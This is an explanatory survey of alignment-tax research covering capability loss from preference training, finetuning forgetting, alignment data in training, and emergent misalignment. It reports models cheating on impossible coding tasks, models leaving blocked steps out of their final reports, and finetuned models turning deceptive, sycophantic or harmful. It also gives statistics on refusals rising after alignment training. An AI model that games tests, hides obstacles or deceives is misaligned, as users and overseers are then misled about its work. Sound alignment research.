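$$J_{\text{RLHF}}(\theta)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

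J_RLHF is the usual RLHF objective, the average reward minus the drift penalty. The added term, weighted by γ, rewards the model for predicting passages from the pretraining data. The drift penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so it probably did little to protect skills that those prompts rarely used. The pretraining data covers a much wider range than those prompts do.

Mixing pretraining text into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced the losses in ability and hardly changed the raters' preferences. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that some losses remained. It also reports that reinforcement learning with the pretraining mix took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, under 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

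OpenAI also finetuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN or T0, two collections of standard language tasks. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. Classification and question answering, which such collections cover well, made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the loss as a difference between two averages. If c_k(p) is model p's score on the k-th of K capability tests, then

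$$C(p)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k(p),\qquad \text{tax}=C(p_{\text{before}})-C(p_{\text{after}})$$

If a model averages 77% before alignment training and 72% afterwards, its alignment tax is five percentage points. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the tax can also be negative, which means the model became more capable.

The measured change in ability depends on which model is used as the baseline. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses the pretrained model, while Kim and colleagues start from models that already have instruction training, so their comparison leaves out any gains or losses from that earlier training.

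An average can also hide a large loss on one task. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) repeated a DPO run with eight random seeds and tested three tasks separately. Scores fell by 0.55 on an extraction task, too little to detect, by 3.52 on producing JSON, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The average fall of 11.4 describes none of the three well. The JSON score fell even though 171 of the 549 training pairs covered that kind of task.

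Capability tests do not show some drawbacks of alignment training. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites earlier studies in which alignment training made models' outputs less varied and made their confidence a less reliable guide to whether they were right.

### Which preference pairs cost the most ability

Kim and colleagues looked for the cause of the tax in the training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct with DPO on HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Their capability average covers general knowledge, science questions, programming, mathematics and IFEval, so it partly measures instruction following.

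One warning sign is how strongly the starting model already favours one of the two answers. The researchers measure this with the difference in average log-probability per token:

$$\Delta p_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\log p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. If the difference is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer and has little to learn from the pair. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong tendency, which may take large changes to the model's parameters. The researchers sorted the pairs into five equal groups by this risk and trained Llama separately on each. The group with the lowest risk cost 0.08 points of capability, and the group with the highest cost 3.48. The riskiest pairs also taught the model less about the preferences.

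A second warning sign is a difference in length. DPO's training signal depends on a margin m, which measures how far the model has moved toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. Let r_w and r_l be the average change in log-probability per token for the two answers. The margin is then

$$m=|y_w|\,r_w-|y_l|\,r_l=\bar r\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)+(r_w-r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

where r̄ is the average of r_w and r_l, and ℓ̄ is the average length. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The margin grows by 2, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Pairs with the most similar lengths cost 0.38 points and those with the most different lengths cost 2.19, though the loss did not rise steadily across the groups in between.

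The third measure is how much vocabulary a pair shares with the capability tests. It made little difference to the tax, but pairs with more shared vocabulary generally taught the preferences less well. Kim and colleagues combined the three measures and trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest overall risk. These are the results for harmlessness, in percentage points:

| Training pairs | Capability lost, Llama | Preference accuracy gained, Llama | Capability lost, Qwen |
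|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.42 | 8.67 | 1.49 |
| A random 5% | 1.08 | 7.00 | 0.70 |
| The selected 5% | 0.93 | 10.82 | 0.13 |

For Llama, training on less data accounts for almost all of the reduction in the alignment tax. Training on a random sample cut the tax by 4.3 points, and selecting the data carefully cut it by only another 0.15. Selection had more effect on how well Llama learned the preferences, and it noticeably reduced Qwen's alignment tax.

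Preference accuracy is the share of unseen pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Scoring well takes little factual knowledge or skill, so the measure is fairly independent of capability. But it is weak evidence of better behaviour, because the model never writes an answer. It also favours short answers, since every additional token lowers the probability of the whole text. This may partly explain why Llama started at 45% on the harmlessness pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

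### CapTrack: ability, habits and execution

Companies often finetune a finished assistant again for their own field. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) studied what this damages. They trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO or both. They grouped the results of 28 existing benchmarks by whether they measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, or how reliably it carries out instructions.

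SFT lowered scores much more than DPO did, by an average of 12.7% compared with 2.4%. These percentages are relative to the original score, so a fall from 50 to 45 counts as 10%. The two methods used different data, but scores still fell by only 2.7% after DPO in a run under matched conditions.

SFT lowered Gemma's results on knowledge and skills by 11.3% and Llama's by 4.3%, mostly in mathematics and programming, while Qwen's stayed about the same. Llama's results in other languages fell by as much as 29.4%. Standard tests can miss such losses. After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on IFEval but lost 16.4% on multilingual tests.

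Some of the largest changes were in habits and execution:

| Change after SFT (%) | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and similar formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |
| Coverage of relevant information | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Instruction following | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |

Thede and colleagues count all of these as forgetting, although they acknowledge that some changes are not harmful in every application. A lawyer may want a shorter answer with fewer lists, but an answer that omits relevant information is usually worse. They also treat more frequent refusals of underspecified tasks as a loss. Gemma refused such tasks far more often after SFT, and some of those refusals may have been sensible.

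DPO after SFT can undo part of the damage. It shrank Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7% and raised the model's coverage of relevant information above the original level. One more round of training is unlikely to have retaught everything SFT had removed, so the model probably still had some of these abilities after SFT but used them less. But DPO also made Llama and Qwen refuse fewer unsafe requests, and in the Arena-Hard comparisons it lowered some models' knowledge.

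Replacing the legal data with general data from Tülu 3 did not reliably prevent the losses, and neither did LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. Models with fewer added parameters forgot less but also learned less about law. Blending the finetuned model with the original had the same drawback.

### Alignment data in reinforcement learning and pretraining

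An alignment tax is not inevitable. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with conversations that reward traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They compared it with a model that had the same amount of training on the standard data alone:

| Test | Standard training | With 5% alignment data |
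|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 |

All four scores are higher with the alignment data, by an average of 4.5 points, but only the differences on GPQA and SWE-Bench Pro are statistically significant. Neither column shows the model before reinforcement learning, so the table compares two ways of training, and both models may have gained or lost other abilities during training. The researchers don't explain why conversations about good conduct should improve programming. Each model appears to come from a single training run, so some of the difference may be chance variation between runs.

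The model trained with alignment data also did better on 44 of 53 tests of conduct and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 points. But some of these tests measure factual accuracy or the quality of health advice, and a model that scores higher on graduate science should do better on those anyway. Ability is less likely to explain gains on tests of whether a model cheats on impossible programming tasks. On one such test, a model whose alignment data covered only health scored 0.400 for avoiding cheating, compared with 0.136 after standard training.

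Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model trained with the original reward improved on seven. This is fairly strong evidence that the improvement depended on what the training rewarded and that the conversations alone were not enough.

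The other possible explanation was that the model with alignment data refused more often. It refused in 23.9% of cases on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model. In ordinary chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which capability tests would not detect but some users would notice. On the questions that both models answered, the model with alignment data still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

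The *Alignment Pretraining* study intervened earlier. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems as about 1% of their pretraining text. In scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. After both models went through identical SFT and DPO and were prompted to behave well, the rates were 34% and 9%.

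This did come with a tax, although instruction following hardly changed:

| When the model saw the documents | MMLU | ARC Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 35 | 66 | 49 |
| Throughout pretraining | 51 | 74 | 30 | 55 | 45 |
| Only in the last tenth | 47 | 83 | 37 | 58 | 47 |
| Only in the last hundredth | 47 | 83 | 36 | 63 | 47 |

Scores fell by two to four points on average, but those for reasoning about everyday objects (PIQA) and simple science questions (ARC Easy) each fell by 11 points when the documents were included throughout pretraining. The researchers describe MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but they fell by six points in both versions trained on the documents late. The researchers lacked the resources to repeat the pretraining runs, so they don't know how much of this is due to chance.

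Reduced ability can't explain the better conduct. A model that couldn't understand the questions would choose the misaligned action about half the time, because the researchers tested both orders of the answers. A model that chooses it only 9% of the time must be able to tell the actions apart. By the same reasoning, the ordinary model's 45% rate may partly reflect guessing, so it isn't clear evidence of bad tendencies.

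The documents described situations like those in one set of questions, so the model might have learned the expected choices. But misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set with no matching documents. The test still measures which of two described actions a model picks, and a model may act differently when carrying out a real task.

### Emergent misalignment

Finetuning on a narrow task can also make a model's behavior worse. Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. This effect is known as emergent misalignment.

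A less capable model can produce similar results on some tests. If it no longer knows a fact, a judge may count its mistake as a hallucination. If it can't defend a correct answer, it may give in to the user and appear sycophantic. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, designed a benchmark called EMERGE to separate the two causes. They finetuned eight open models on 13 datasets, most of which contained bad advice or wrong answers on one subject, and tested each of the 104 results as follows:

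1. They asked the original and finetuned models the same questions about eight kinds of misconduct, including deception and discrimination. They left out questions on the subject of the finetuning, because bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice is not a wider change.
2. Two model judges from different families discarded incoherent answers and graded the rest.
3. They tested both models on science questions (ARC-Challenge), GSM8K and IFEval, which need no judge. If the average fell by more than five points while misconduct rose, they flagged the result as possibly caused by lost capability.
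4. They finetuned a control model in the same way, but on good answers. For 12 of the datasets, the prompts were identical too.

If r is the share of answers that show a certain kind of misconduct, the shift is

$$\Delta=\frac{r_{\text{after}}-r_{\text{before}}}{1-r_{\text{before}}}$$

The shift is the increase in the misconduct rate as a fraction of the largest increase possible, so a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5. This scale can make a small rise look large when misconduct was already common. For example, Gemma-4-31B's deception rate started at 70% and rose by 12 points on average, which is a shift of about 0.4.

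These are the averages over all 13 datasets for five of the models:

| Model | Shift toward misconduct | Change in capability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |

Ministral and Gemma-3-4B exceeded the five-point limit. Ministral also had the largest shift, so lost capability may account for some of that shift. But Qwen3-8B's conduct worsened slightly more than Gemma-3-4B's while its capability score rose, so lost capability can't be the general explanation.

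The matched comparison provides stronger evidence. It concentrates on the four behaviours for which the judge compares an answer with a known reference, since these are the ones that ignorance could most easily imitate:

| Behaviour | Correlation of the shift with capability change | Shift after harmful examples | Shift after good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | −0.27 | 0.254 | 0.029 |
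| Sycophancy | −0.07 | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Deception | −0.16 | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| Discrimination | −0.04 | 0.236 | −0.007 |

A negative correlation means models that lost more capability tended to behave worse, but all four correlations are weak. The average shift was 0.26 for harmful examples and −0.02 for good ones. Models trained on harmful examples lost 1.4 points of capability and the controls gained 0.1, a difference of only 1.5 points.

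Suppose Ministral's entire shift on these four behaviours, 0.63 on average, came from its 6.7-point loss in capability, and that the effect is proportional to the loss. Each point lost would then produce a shift of about 0.09, so a difference of 1.5 points would produce a shift of 0.14. The actual difference between harmful and good examples was 0.28, so even under this extreme assumption, lost capability would explain only roughly half of it.

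Conduct also affects capability scores, a limitation of the method that a matched control can't remove. After finetuning on incorrect legal advice, models scored 10.6 points lower on ARC-Challenge's science questions but only 0.3 points lower on IFEval. They may have lost some scientific knowledge or learned to choose wrong answers. In the second case, the five-point flag would count part of the misalignment as lost capability. Retesting the models after giving them a few correct examples would help distinguish the two explanations, since a quick recovery would suggest that the knowledge was still there.

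The large shift in deception is also less certain than it appears. The judges' agreement with human labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.44 and 0.36 for deception, compared with averages of about 0.6. Each model also had only one training run per dataset.

Qwen3.8-27B's average shift was only 0.001, but this may be because the training had little effect rather than because the model resists misalignment. The researchers' method altered only some parts of the model's unusual network, and the model showed no change even when they trained it directly to hallucinate or to flatter users.

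Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether their alignment training protects a model from this kind of damage. After finetuning on bad medical advice, a model without reinforcement learning lost 0.36 on a general misalignment test, while the model with alignment training lost 0.08. Both became worse at health questions. The protection may come from reinforcement learning in general, since the comparison model had received none. *Alignment Pretraining* found that its synthetic documents gave no protection.

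### Guessing and unreported obstacles in late 2026

Released models show the same separation between ability and conduct. Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. If W is the number of wrong answers and A is the number of times the model declines to answer, its "hallucination rate" is

$$\frac{W}{W+A}$$

Correct answers aren't part of the formula, so a model can't lower its rate simply by knowing more. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, although it ranked that model second on its general index. In late October, the rates were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon on the general index, so in this pair the more capable model guessed more often. The models ran at different effort settings, which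 may affect the comparison.

The number of false answers users get depends on how much a model knows as well as how often it guesses when it doesn't know. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on 59% of the rest is wrong on 5.9% of all questions. One that knows 40% and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest is wrong on 6.6%. The first model is far more useful, but the fact that it gave an answer is weaker evidence that it knew the answer.

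OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports another case in which models were not candid about their work. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who reads only the model's final report may believe that it finished the job.

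Additional instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. The models could therefore report many of the obstacles they had left out, but did not do so reliably without the instructions.
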